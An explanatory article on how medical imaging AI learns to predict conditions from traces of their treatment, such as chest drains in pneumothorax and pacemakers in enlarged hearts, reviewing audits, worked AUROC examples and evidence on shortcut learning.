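# Treatment artifacts: when medical AI predicts a condition from traces of its treatment

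## What is a treatment artifact, and why does a model learn it?

A treatment artifact is a trace that the treatment of a condition leaves in medical data, such as a tube on an X-ray or a drug in a patient's record. Artificial intelligence (AI) models trained on hospital data can learn to predict a condition from these traces. The best-known case involves pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. The drain is visible on X-rays taken while it is in place, so hospital archives contain many X-rays that are labeled "pneumothorax" and also show a drain. A model can score well on these X-rays by detecting the drain.

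The labels usually don't distinguish treated from untreated patients. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which software labelled by searching the written reports. A report can mention a pneumothorax whether it was written before or after the drain was inserted.

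Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. The detector they examined did much better on films with chest drains than on films without, so it was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

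Whether a trace does harm depends on the point of use, the moment in a patient's care at which the model should give its prediction. A tool that sorts incoming X-rays so that a radiologist reads the urgent ones first is used before treatment, when there is no drain. For this tool, the drain is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it where people use the model.

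*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "shortcut learning" and applied it to failures from many fields. One network recognised cows by the grass around them. Another, built to detect pneumonia, used a metal token on the X-ray to identify the hospital, then based its prediction partly on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Many such associations arise by chance or from the way the data were collected. The association between chest drains and pneumothorax is more consistent because doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so X-rays from more hospitals will mostly show the same association.

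### An invented example

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 films with these counts:

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Some patients have a drain but no pneumothorax, either because the drain is there to remove fluid or because the lung has already re-expanded. A very crude model could score an X-ray 1 if it shows a drain and 0 if it does not.

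Prevalence is the share of a group that has the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. It depends on prevalence, so if only 1% of patients had a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 7%.

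The most common summary score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random case with the condition above a random case without it, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) puts a model without predictive ability at 0.5. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one film with pneumothorax and one without:

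- In 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs the film with pneumothorax has the higher score.
- In 80 × 90 = 7,200 pairs both films show a drain, and in 20 × 810 = 16,200 pairs neither does. These 23,400 ties count as 11,700.
- In 20 × 90 = 1,800 pairs the film without pneumothorax has the higher score.

The overall AUROC is (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85, which looks respectable. But the AUROC is much higher for drained cases than for undrained ones when each group is compared with the same 900 negatives. A drained case ranks above the 810 undrained negatives and ties with the 90 drained ones, so the AUROC for drained cases is (810 + 45) / 900 = 0.95. An undrained case ties with the 810 undrained negatives and ranks below the 90 drained ones, so the AUROC for undrained cases is 405 / 900 = 0.45. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85.

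The rule flags none of the 20 untreated patients, and it cannot rank one undrained film above another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for this pattern, in which a good overall score conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup. The rule is right on all 890 aligned cases, which fit the shortcut (ill and drained, or well and undrained), and wrong on all 110 misaligned cases (ill and undrained, or well and drained).

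Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, does not reveal the problem either. Suppose 80 of 170 films with a drain show a pneumothorax, as do 20 of 830 films without one. A model that outputs 47% for every film with a drain and 2.4% for every film without one is perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 films. If the same 100 people already had a pneumothorax before anyone placed a drain, the model would output 2.4% for every film taken at that point, although the true share is 10%. Its AUROC on those films would be 0.5.

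In the NIH test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, an automatic labeller marked a drain on 10,494 of the 22,931 films without pneumothorax, a far larger share than the 10% in the invented example. These labels are rough. The team inspected five images by eye, and three of them were marked as having no drain but did contain one. A rule that predicts pneumothorax from the drain alone would therefore score differently from one collection to the next.

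### Why training takes the drain

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights until its average error on the training data is small. That average does not reflect why a feature predicts the label. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out that in clinical prediction generally, such training does not distinguish clues about the patient's state from judgments clinicians have already made.

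On the invented films, a model can cut its error by about a third by detecting the drain, without learning anything about lungs. The usual error measure, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model with no useful feature does best by predicting 10% for every film, which gives an average error of 0.325. A model that uses only the drain predicts 47% for films with a drain and 2.4% for films without one, which lowers the average error to 0.212.

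Testing on held-back films does not expose this, because developers usually split their data at random, so the test films show drains in the same proportions as the training films. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a toy network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random once the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Its score on pictures with the original layout could not reveal this, since either location or shape gives the right answer there.

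Researchers still use drains to create this situation on purpose. One experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a training set of 576 films with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. A model can label all of these films correctly by detecting either the drain or the pneumothorax, so which one it learns to detect depends on something other than the labels.

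Ordinary hospital data include undrained cases, so training gives a model some reward for detecting the disease itself, but the disease is much harder to see than a drain. Dumbrique, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) note in *Pneumothorax detection and segmentation from chest X-ray radiographs* that the only visible sign is often a thin displaced line, the edge of the pleura (the membrane around the lung). People miss it too, and the reported sensitivity for portable X-rays of patients lying on their backs ranges from 9% to 75%, according to *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*.

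How much a model relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as on how well the feature predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, called these properties availability and predictivity and varied them independently. In one test, each picture held a circle and a square whose colours helped predict the class, and the team changed the sizes of the shapes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to rely on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. A drain, a long tube with clear edges, is plausibly easier to extract than a faint pleural line, although Hermann and colleagues did not test X-rays.

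Image size may add to the problem. Developers commonly shrink chest X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, far below the resolution at which hospitals take them, and this blurs small findings. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) illustrates the effect with a lung nodule. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) found that, across five datasets, the best AUROC for pneumothorax rose from 0.892 at 224 pixels to 0.915 at 512, while the best for an enlarged heart, which is a large and obvious shape, stayed at 0.887.

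*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) found that detection of chest tubes also gets worse at low resolution, so shrinking a film may not simply erase the pleural line and leave the drain visible. Some of the gain that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured could come from sharper drains, since their scores do not separate films with drains from films without.

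### Does the easy feature crowd out the hard one?

A model could learn both the drain and the pleural line, but work from 2020 suggested that it often would not. Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change its predictions. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks trained on this task do represent the photograph internally, even though their predictions ignore it. If medical models behave the same way, a detector that relies on drains may also contain information about the pleural line that it doesn't use.

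*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this crowding-out happens in one small, two-layer network. In its task, the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input nearly always matches the answer. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the weight on the third input grows first and exponentially fast. The network is soon right on almost all examples by a comfortable margin, so little error remains to drive further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input matches the answer and to zero on examples where it doesn't.

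The theorem assumes that the share of misaligned cases shrinks towards zero, so it does not describe a hospital where one pneumothorax in five has no drain. For a constant share, there is only preliminary evidence, which suggests a milder effect in which the network eventually learns the true rule but also retains the shortcut.

Would more data solve the problem, then? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a conditional answer. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. With *N* training examples, a rule costs

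*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a small *L*. The true sign has a larger *L* and, if it predicts better, a smaller *D*. The true sign wins once *N* exceeds the difference in *L* divided by the difference in *D*. With invented figures, a rule that takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per film pays off after 50,000 films. If it saves nothing, no quantity of films is enough.

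The theory predicts that with still more data, the learner will switch to whatever combination of features predicts best, even if it includes features that will fail elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on altered images of handwritten digits, and the networks changed features as predicted. For pneumothorax, this implies that a larger archive would not make a model stop using the drain, because when the pleural line is too faint to be conclusive, the line and drain together predict the label better than the line alone.

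### Two faults that need separate remedies

Treatment can mislead a model in two ways. One is temporal leakage, the use of information that did not yet exist, or was not yet visible, when the model would make its prediction. For example, hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge, but *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* documents models that use them to predict events during the same stay. Some codes nearly restate the outcome, such as a code for brain death in a model that predicts death in hospital.

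The other fault is dependence on care-process signals, meaning information that comes from clinicians' actions (orders, tests, treatments, notes) rather than from the patient's body alone. Yang and colleagues give the example of an order that a doctor places after suspecting that a patient is getting worse. The order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so the model isn't using information from the future. But no such order exists for a patient whom nobody yet suspects of being ill.

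The same record entry can cause either a temporal leak or a treatment artifact. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and orders antibiotics at 14:00. A model that receives this order as an input to its noon prediction has a temporal leak. A model that makes its prediction at 15:00 may use the order legitimately, but its accuracy then doesn't show how accurate it would have been at noon. Usage in the field is looser. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* counts treatment information, such as antibiotics for sepsis, as a form of information leak. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can fix temporal leakage by freezing each record as it stood at the moment of prediction, but this doesn't change the 15:00 model, because the order was already in the record by then.

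It doesn't address the chest drain either. The tube is already in the image when the model receives it, so checking timestamps would not detect the problem.

To detect the dependence, evaluators have to score the model on patients before anyone has begun to investigate or treat them. Health records don't directly record when a doctor first suspected the condition, so researchers use a recognition proxy, a recorded event such as the first antibiotic or culture order, and count only the predictions made before it. Yang and colleagues warn that a doctor may have been worried for some time before ordering anything, and may already have asked for extra measurements. A good score on these predictions is therefore evidence that the model can predict the condition before the recorded order, but not necessarily before the doctor suspected it.

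## How much do pneumothorax detectors depend on chest drains?

Evaluators can measure how much a detector depends on chest drains by scoring it separately on X-rays with and without drains. The NIH labels don't record drains, so someone first has to mark which X-rays show them.

### The 2019 audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a public copy of CheXNet, a 2017 detector that many later studies use as a baseline. The copy used DenseNet-121, a standard image network, and was trained on the NIH films to detect 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then marked each pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained.

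Four in five pneumothorax cases had a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A random film without pneumothorax therefore had a 6% chance of scoring higher than a random case with a drain, and a 23% chance of scoring higher than a random case without one.

Positive predictive value was 0.90 for drained cases and 0.60 for undrained ones. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in detection, because undrained cases were a quarter as common as drained ones. If the team counted the same false alarms against both groups, a model that detected both equally well would still have a value of about 0.69 for undrained cases when its value for drained cases was 0.90.

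The three AUROCs don't quite fit together. If the team compared both groups with the same negatives, the overall AUROC should be the average of the other two, weighted by their shares of cases, as in the invented example. With 80% of cases drained, that average is 0.91, whereas the overall figure of 0.87 would fit a drained share of about 59%. In the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used for the standard NIH test set, 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax films (63%) show a drain, although the 2019 audit may have used different test films. The gap between 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without doesn't depend on the drained share.

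### Other models and other hospitals

Better training data did not remove the gap. *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) reported expert-level detection after training on 657,954 images. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.94 on 1,962 NIH films whose labels radiologists had reviewed and agreed on. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) cites a 13.2% drop in that model's sensitivity on data without chest drains and gives its AUROC without drains as 0.890.

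Graf and colleagues also ran two public models on the same films. CheXNet scored 0.914 on drained cases and 0.816 on undrained ones, and the other model scored 0.858 and 0.787. The gap for CheXNet is smaller here than in the 2019 audit, perhaps partly because radiologists had corrected the labels. An X-ray wrongly labelled "pneumothorax" counts as a miss when the model correctly gives it a low score, and such errors may be more common where there is no drain. Only 39 of the 195 pneumothoraces had no drain, so a few films could shift the undrained scores noticeably.

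Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, changed the training data. They trained DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford, then tested it on both CheXpert and NIH films. Each test used 300 films with pneumothorax and 300 without. These are the average AUROCs over three training runs:

| Training films | CheXpert, drained | CheXpert, undrained | NIH, drained | NIH, undrained |
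|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as many films raised the scores in every column, but the gap only narrowed from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on the NIH films. This range of training sizes is too small to show what would happen with hundreds of thousands of films. The larger gap on the NIH films suggests that what the model had learned about drains carried over to another hospital better than what it had learned about lungs.

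None of the 300 films without pneumothorax showed a drain, so responding to drains could only improve the model's results. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging marked the CheXpert drains. They discarded films they couldn't agree on, so the drains left in the test may have been the more conspicuous ones.

### Are undrained cases simply harder?

A performance gap between drained and undrained cases does not prove that a model uses the drain. Doctors sometimes leave a small pneumothorax to heal under observation, so the undrained group might contain smaller ones. A model that used only the lung's appearance would then also do worse on that group.

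In 2020, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*. They collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 with a pneumothorax and 4,782 without. They recorded whether a drain was present in each X-ray and the size of each pneumothorax. They then tested CheXNet and a second model, both trained on public data with labels extracted from reports.

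Both models detected larger pneumothoraces better than smaller ones. CheXNet's AUROC was 0.722 for one-sided pneumothoraces under 1 cm wide and 0.818 for those over 2 cm. The second model's AUROCs were 0.666 and 0.735.

But size does not account for the effect of drains. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, published a fuller breakdown for the 1,476 one-sided cases. The last column of this table compares undrained cases with controls (films without pneumothorax) that do show a drain, so a model that responds to drains will tend to rank them the wrong way round:

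| Width of the air gap | Drained cases | Undrained cases | CheXNet's AUROC, undrained cases against drained controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 446 (41%) | 170 (43%) | 0.593 |
| 1–2 cm | 341 (32%) | 107 (27%) | 0.483 |
| Over 2 cm | 295 (27%) | 117 (30%) | 0.550 |

(The published table prints 285 for the largest drained cases, but its totals require 295.)

The drained and undrained groups have nearly the same mix of sizes, though the undrained group has a slightly larger share of wide gaps. One likely reason is that a film with a drain shows the air that remains after treatment has begun, so a pneumothorax that was large at first may look small.

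Small size does not explain CheXNet's poor scores on undrained pneumothoraces, because it did no better on large ones. Its ranking was no better than chance for gaps wider than 1 cm and slightly better than chance for the smallest gaps (95% confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.542 to 0.644). For pneumothoraces over 2 cm, the AUROC was 0.550 when only the controls had drains and 0.875 when only the cases did.

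These two comparisons are extremes. Only 627 of the 4,782 controls had a drain, so a model in ordinary use would seldom have to rank an undrained case against a drained control. The published figures also allow an estimate of how well CheXNet ranks pairs in which both films have a drain or neither does. For large pneumothoraces, the overall AUROC of 0.818 is an average over all pairs, and the two extremes account for about 66% of them, so the average for the remaining pairs has to be about 0.74. CheXNet had therefore learned something about the lung as well as about drains.

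The controls have a weakness too. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), who retrained a detector to reduce the effect of drains, warn in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that some drained controls may contain leftover air that nobody can see on the film. If CheXNet ranked these films highly, that would count as an error only because the label is wrong. This could explain a little of the poor performance, but a model is unlikely to detect air that radiologists can't see.

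Rudolph and colleagues also ran CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from an emergency unit. The films contained no drains or other foreign material, and doctors in the unit usually see patients for the first time, so the test conditions were close to those in which a triage tool would be used. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the combined judgement of three trainee radiologists and 0.837 for that of three trainees from other specialties.

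The test favours visible cases, because senior radiologists made the reference diagnosis from the same X-rays, and a trainee had preselected the films in a way that may have favoured clear findings. Undrained pneumothoraces can be hard to see, but these were evidently visible to people, so that difficulty is a weaker explanation for CheXNet's low score.

CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from the published 0.889 to 0.719 on these emergency films. A change of hospital can also lower a model's score, but CheXNet matched or beat its published AUROC for fluid around the lung, consolidation, pneumonia and lung nodules. Its AUROC for lung masses did fall, from 0.868 to 0.750, so drains may not explain the whole decline for pneumothorax.

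### Models that did as well without drains

Some detectors perform equally or almost equally well with and without drains. Graf and colleagues built several detectors using X-rays from a private collection. One cropped each X-ray to the lungs before classifying it, and its AUROC was 0.941 both with and without drains. Another used only patches from the top and bottom of each lung, where small pneumothoraces tend to appear, and it scored 0.946 with drains and 0.878 without. Their best system combined these two with a third model and scored 0.960 with drains and 0.948 without.

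These results come from the same 39 undrained cases as before, so small differences between the models mean little. The team also tested the system on a more realistic task, searching 20,000 X-ray studies for films in which it detected a pneumothorax but no drain, and whose written report mentioned no pneumothorax. The search found 62 such films, and a radiologist confirmed nine as missed cases, which a detector that recognised only drains could not have found.

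The most detailed contrary evidence comes from Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product that detects 124 findings, including chest drains. The test set contained 2,557 X-ray studies from private clinics in Australia and a public US collection. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled every study. They could consult the patient's earlier and later images, clinical reports and the reports of any chest CT scans, which can show air that an ordinary X-ray misses.

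Seah and colleagues scored simple pneumothorax separately from tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and other central structures towards the opposite side. The product did at least as well without drains:

| | Cases | Undrained cases | AUROC, all studies | AUROC, studies without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax | 166 | 65 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Tension pneumothorax | 49 | 39 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

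For simple pneumothorax, the confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.002 to a gain of 0.011. Even that loss is well below 0.05, which the team had set as the smallest loss that would matter clinically.

The test could have exposed a model that relied on drains. A drain was present in 101 of the 166 studies with simple pneumothorax and 179 of the 2,391 without it. A rule based only on whether a drain was present would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.77 on all studies and 0.50 on those without drains. No drop close to that size occurred.

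Annalise.ai, which sells the product, funded the study. Nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were seconded to it, including one of the three radiologists who set the reference labels. Oakden-Rayner was a co-author and declared no competing interests. The test films came from the same sources as the training films, although no patient appeared in both sets. Seah and colleagues say the result needs checking on outside data.

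They attribute it to the training labels, because a network that must report the drain and the pneumothorax separately has to tell them apart. As circumstantial support, they note that the largest drop, to 0.968 for simple pneumothorax, was in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup they tested that the training labels did not cover. But pneumothoraces are also harder to see on films of these patients, which could explain the drop too.

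The study had no comparison model trained on the same films without drain labels, so it cannot show that the labels made the difference. Seah and colleagues suggest that the product's high accuracy may have helped, since a model that can already detect the pneumothorax gains less from other clues. Either way, the study is good evidence that this product could detect undrained pneumothoraces in data like its training data, but it provides little information about the public models that showed large gaps.

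### Vision-language models

The detectors described so far learned from a fixed list of labels. Newer vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with their written reports. Many use an approach called CLIP, which trains one network to represent images and another to represent text, so that an X-ray and its report have similar representations. A user can then check an X-ray for a condition by describing the condition in words, without training the model on labelled examples of it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

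Models that learn from reports may still learn the shortcut, since reports can mention the drain alongside the pneumothorax. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on the NIH films by measuring whether each image was closer to a phrase naming pneumothorax or to the phrase "Chest No Findings".

Each model's score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across different levels of sensitivity. The score was adjusted so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains than without.

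CXR-CLIP was the exception and did no better on X-rays with drains, although the paper's abstract says that all six models did worse without them. CXR-CLIP could barely detect pneumothorax, so this result is not a sign of robustness. On X-rays from another hospital collection, its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

All six models were also poorly calibrated. Three of them, including MedCLIP, gave probabilities close to 0.5 for almost every film. MedCLIP still ranked films reasonably well, but a doctor could learn very little about an individual patient from its probabilities.

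In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues kept MedCLIP's image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using 69,625 NIH films labelled for pneumothorax. The classifier's AUROC was 0.839 overall, 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. It was overconfident in both groups, but slightly less so on films with drains.

The 0.028 gap and the 0.17 gap in the 2019 audit probably measure different things, so the smaller one is less reassuring than it looks. Pedersen and colleagues list separate negatives for each group, which suggests that they compared drained cases with drained controls and undrained cases with undrained controls. The scores fit this reading, since the overall AUROC should have been about 0.830 if both groups had shared the same controls.

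When every film in a comparison has a drain, or none does, detecting drains cannot improve the ranking. A rule based only on drains would score exactly 0.5 in both groups, with no gap between them. The scores of 0.840 and 0.812 are therefore evidence that MedCLIP's image network captures real signs of pneumothorax, but the small gap is not evidence that the classifier's output is unaffected by drains.

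The team also looked for the shortcut inside the network by attaching 16 classifiers at successive depths. Confidence on films with pneumothorax rose sharply from the 13th of the 16 blocks. Earlier experiments had found a similar late rise when researchers added artificial marks, such as a red square, to training images. Pedersen and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of shortcut learning. However, confidence also rose on pneumothoraces without drains, so the network may simply recognise the disease in its late blocks.

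Errors in the drain labels make even the small gap hard to interpret. People marked the drains on films with pneumothorax, but the controls, which are films without it, have only rough labels produced by a network. If a model responds to drains, controls with an unnoticed drain would get high scores and lower the AUROC for the undrained group. Controls wrongly marked as drained would be easy to tell apart from the drained pneumothorax films and would raise the AUROC for the drained group. Both errors widen the gap, so mislabelled controls could produce a difference of 0.028 by themselves. Sourget and colleagues trained the labelling network and used its labels in their own tests, so the same errors may have affected their results.

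## Do pacemakers and other signs of treatment mislead models in the same way?

A pacemaker is easy to recognise on a chest X-ray, but it is less closely linked to the diseases that models look for than a chest drain is to a pneumothorax. Doctors implant it to treat a slow heartbeat. The patient may also have heart failure or an enlarged heart, but these need not be the reason for the device. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that pacemakers in CheXpert appear more often on X-rays of enlarged hearts than on those of healthy patients. A pacemaker also stays in the body for years, so it may already be there when a patient arrives with a new complaint. A model that relied on pacemakers would give scores that are too low to patients who have heart failure but no pacemaker.

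### Pacemakers in deliberately skewed data

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network would use this shortcut. The team used X-rays of 1,296 patients who developed acute respiratory failure at a large hospital in 2017 and 2018. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and films and rated how likely heart failure and pneumonia were. The team marked pacemakers by hand and found them in 9% of patients. A DenseNet-121 trained to detect pacemakers reached an AUROC of 0.97.

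The team then trained the same kind of network to detect heart failure, using patients selected so that everyone with heart failure had a pacemaker and nobody else did. Pacemakers and heart failure were not correlated in the 111 test patients. Similar experiments used age, sex, race and body mass index in place of the pacemaker. Because the team created the correlations, these experiments show what a network can do with perfectly correlated data, but not how often ordinary training has this result.

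The paper's abstract uses pacemakers as its example, but the scores it gives (0.66, rising to 0.84 with a remedy) come from the experiment on age. In the pacemaker experiment, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.55, close to chance. A control network trained on patients without the skew did no better, so the low score isn't clear evidence of a shortcut. When the team resampled the test set 1,000 times, the control scored lower than the skewed network in 70% of the comparisons, compared with at most 3% for sex, race and body mass index.

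A shortage of examples could explain the low score. Only about 40 of the 757 patients in the skewed training set had heart failure, and the control set had few more. The study shows that networks can exploit some patient attributes, but it doesn't show this for pacemakers.

The remedy was a form of transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned on one task for another. The team first trained the network on two large public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They then trained it to detect pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, using data in which pneumonia had no correlation with pacemakers. Finally, they froze every layer except the last, which they trained to detect heart failure on the skewed data. Because pacemakers didn't help the network predict pneumonia, the frozen layers should contain little information about them.

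| Training before the skewed data | Layers trained on the skewed data | AUROC for heart failure (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs only | All | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Public chest X-rays | All | 0.81 (0.70–0.89) |
| Public chest X-rays | Last only | 0.82 (0.73–0.90) |
| Public chest X-rays, then pneumonia | Last only | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) |

Most of the improvement came from the public X-rays, even when the whole network could still learn about pacemakers afterwards. This again suggests that the first network mainly lacked examples. For body mass index, however, the public X-rays raised the score only from 0.55 to 0.61, and freezing the early layers raised it to 0.74, so the remedy probably did suppress a shortcut there.

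Jabbour and colleagues also tested the remedy in a more controlled experiment. They slightly blurred every film and set the strength of the blur according to the heart-failure label, so they could vary the skew without changing the patients. A network trained without the skew scored 0.82. When the two strengths of blur were hard to tell apart, skewed training lowered the score to 0.62 and the remedy restored it to 0.82. When they were easy to tell apart, the score fell to 0.53 and the remedy raised it only to 0.69. A pacemaker is about as easy to recognise as the easier blur, which was detected with an AUROC of 0.98. The remedy also helped much less when the pneumonia data had a strong skew of their own.

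Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about pacemakers in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. They trained networks on three sets of 1,395 CheXpert films, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the films showing an enlarged heart also showed a pacemaker. They tested each network on films with the same skew as its training set and on 388 balanced films, where the pacemaker gave no information about heart size. They also used an image generator to erase the pacemakers and measured how far the predicted probability of an enlarged heart fell.

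| Enlarged hearts with a pacemaker in training | AUROC, same skew | AUROC, balanced films | Average fall in probability after erasing the pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

The fully skewed network had learned to detect pacemakers but very little about hearts. Overall, the 75% network ranked the balanced films almost as well as the network trained without skew. Its test score was still misleading, because it scored 0.80 on films with the same skew as its training set but 0.71 on balanced ones. The balanced score is also an average, and Weng and colleagues don't report a separate score for enlarged hearts without a pacemaker.

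An image generator that erases a pacemaker can also change other parts of the image, for instance by shrinking the heart. When the generator erased the pacemaker, the average prediction of the network trained on balanced data hardly changed, so most signs of an enlarged heart probably remained. But individual predictions rose or fell by 0.12 on average, so the edits did change more than the pacemaker.

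The same design gave a similar result for chest drains and pneumothorax in the NIH films. When the training data were fully skewed, the AUROC was 0.98 on films with the same skew and 0.65 on balanced films. In these controlled experiments, networks learned to use a pacemaker at least as readily as a drain.

### Pacemakers in ordinary data

There is less evidence from data that nobody skewed on purpose. In *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Mashhaditafreshi, Tariq and colleagues trained two networks on the combined CheXpert and NIH chest X-rays and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. For an enlarged heart, the AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.744 in one network and from 0.881 to 0.734 in the other. A radiologist reviewed a random sample of the errors and observed that the pacemaker was "closely tied" with an enlarged heart for both models.

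The paper doesn't count the pacemakers or compare results with and without them, so it can't show how much of the fall they caused. The radiologist also found another reason for the errors. Doctors call a heart enlarged when it is more than half as wide as the chest, and the misclassified examples in the paper were all close to that cutoff.

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that seemed to link a different disease, fluid around the lung, with medical devices. They used the classifier to guide edits to a patient's X-ray that would make it look healthy. The classifier rated the edited X-ray healthy although the diseased area had not changed, and they concluded that it associated the disease with the device. Their own editing system, which follows a written description instead, changed the diseased area and left the devices in place. This is only one X-ray,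 so it doesn't show how often a classifier makes this error.

Models may also learn to recognise a device more easily than a disease. In *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, a network using heart ultrasound recordings recognised pacemaker leads and similar devices with an AUROC of 0.89. It scored 0.85 for a severely enlarged left atrium and 0.75 for thickened muscle in the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber.

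Even so, models can find heart disease before patients have received much of their care. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* describes a model that detected a thickened or widened left ventricle from X-rays alone with an AUROC of 0.80. The model did as well or better on X-rays taken before the patient's first echocardiogram. Doctors usually order an echocardiogram early when they investigate a suspected heart problem, so few of these patients are likely to have had a pacemaker already. The comparison tests the effect of pacemakers only indirectly, because it divides the X-rays by date and not by whether a device is present.

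### Metal in bone X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found the gap for chest drains, also examined MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". They trained a DenseNet-169 on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The model's AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for cases with orthopaedic hardware, such as plates and screws, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

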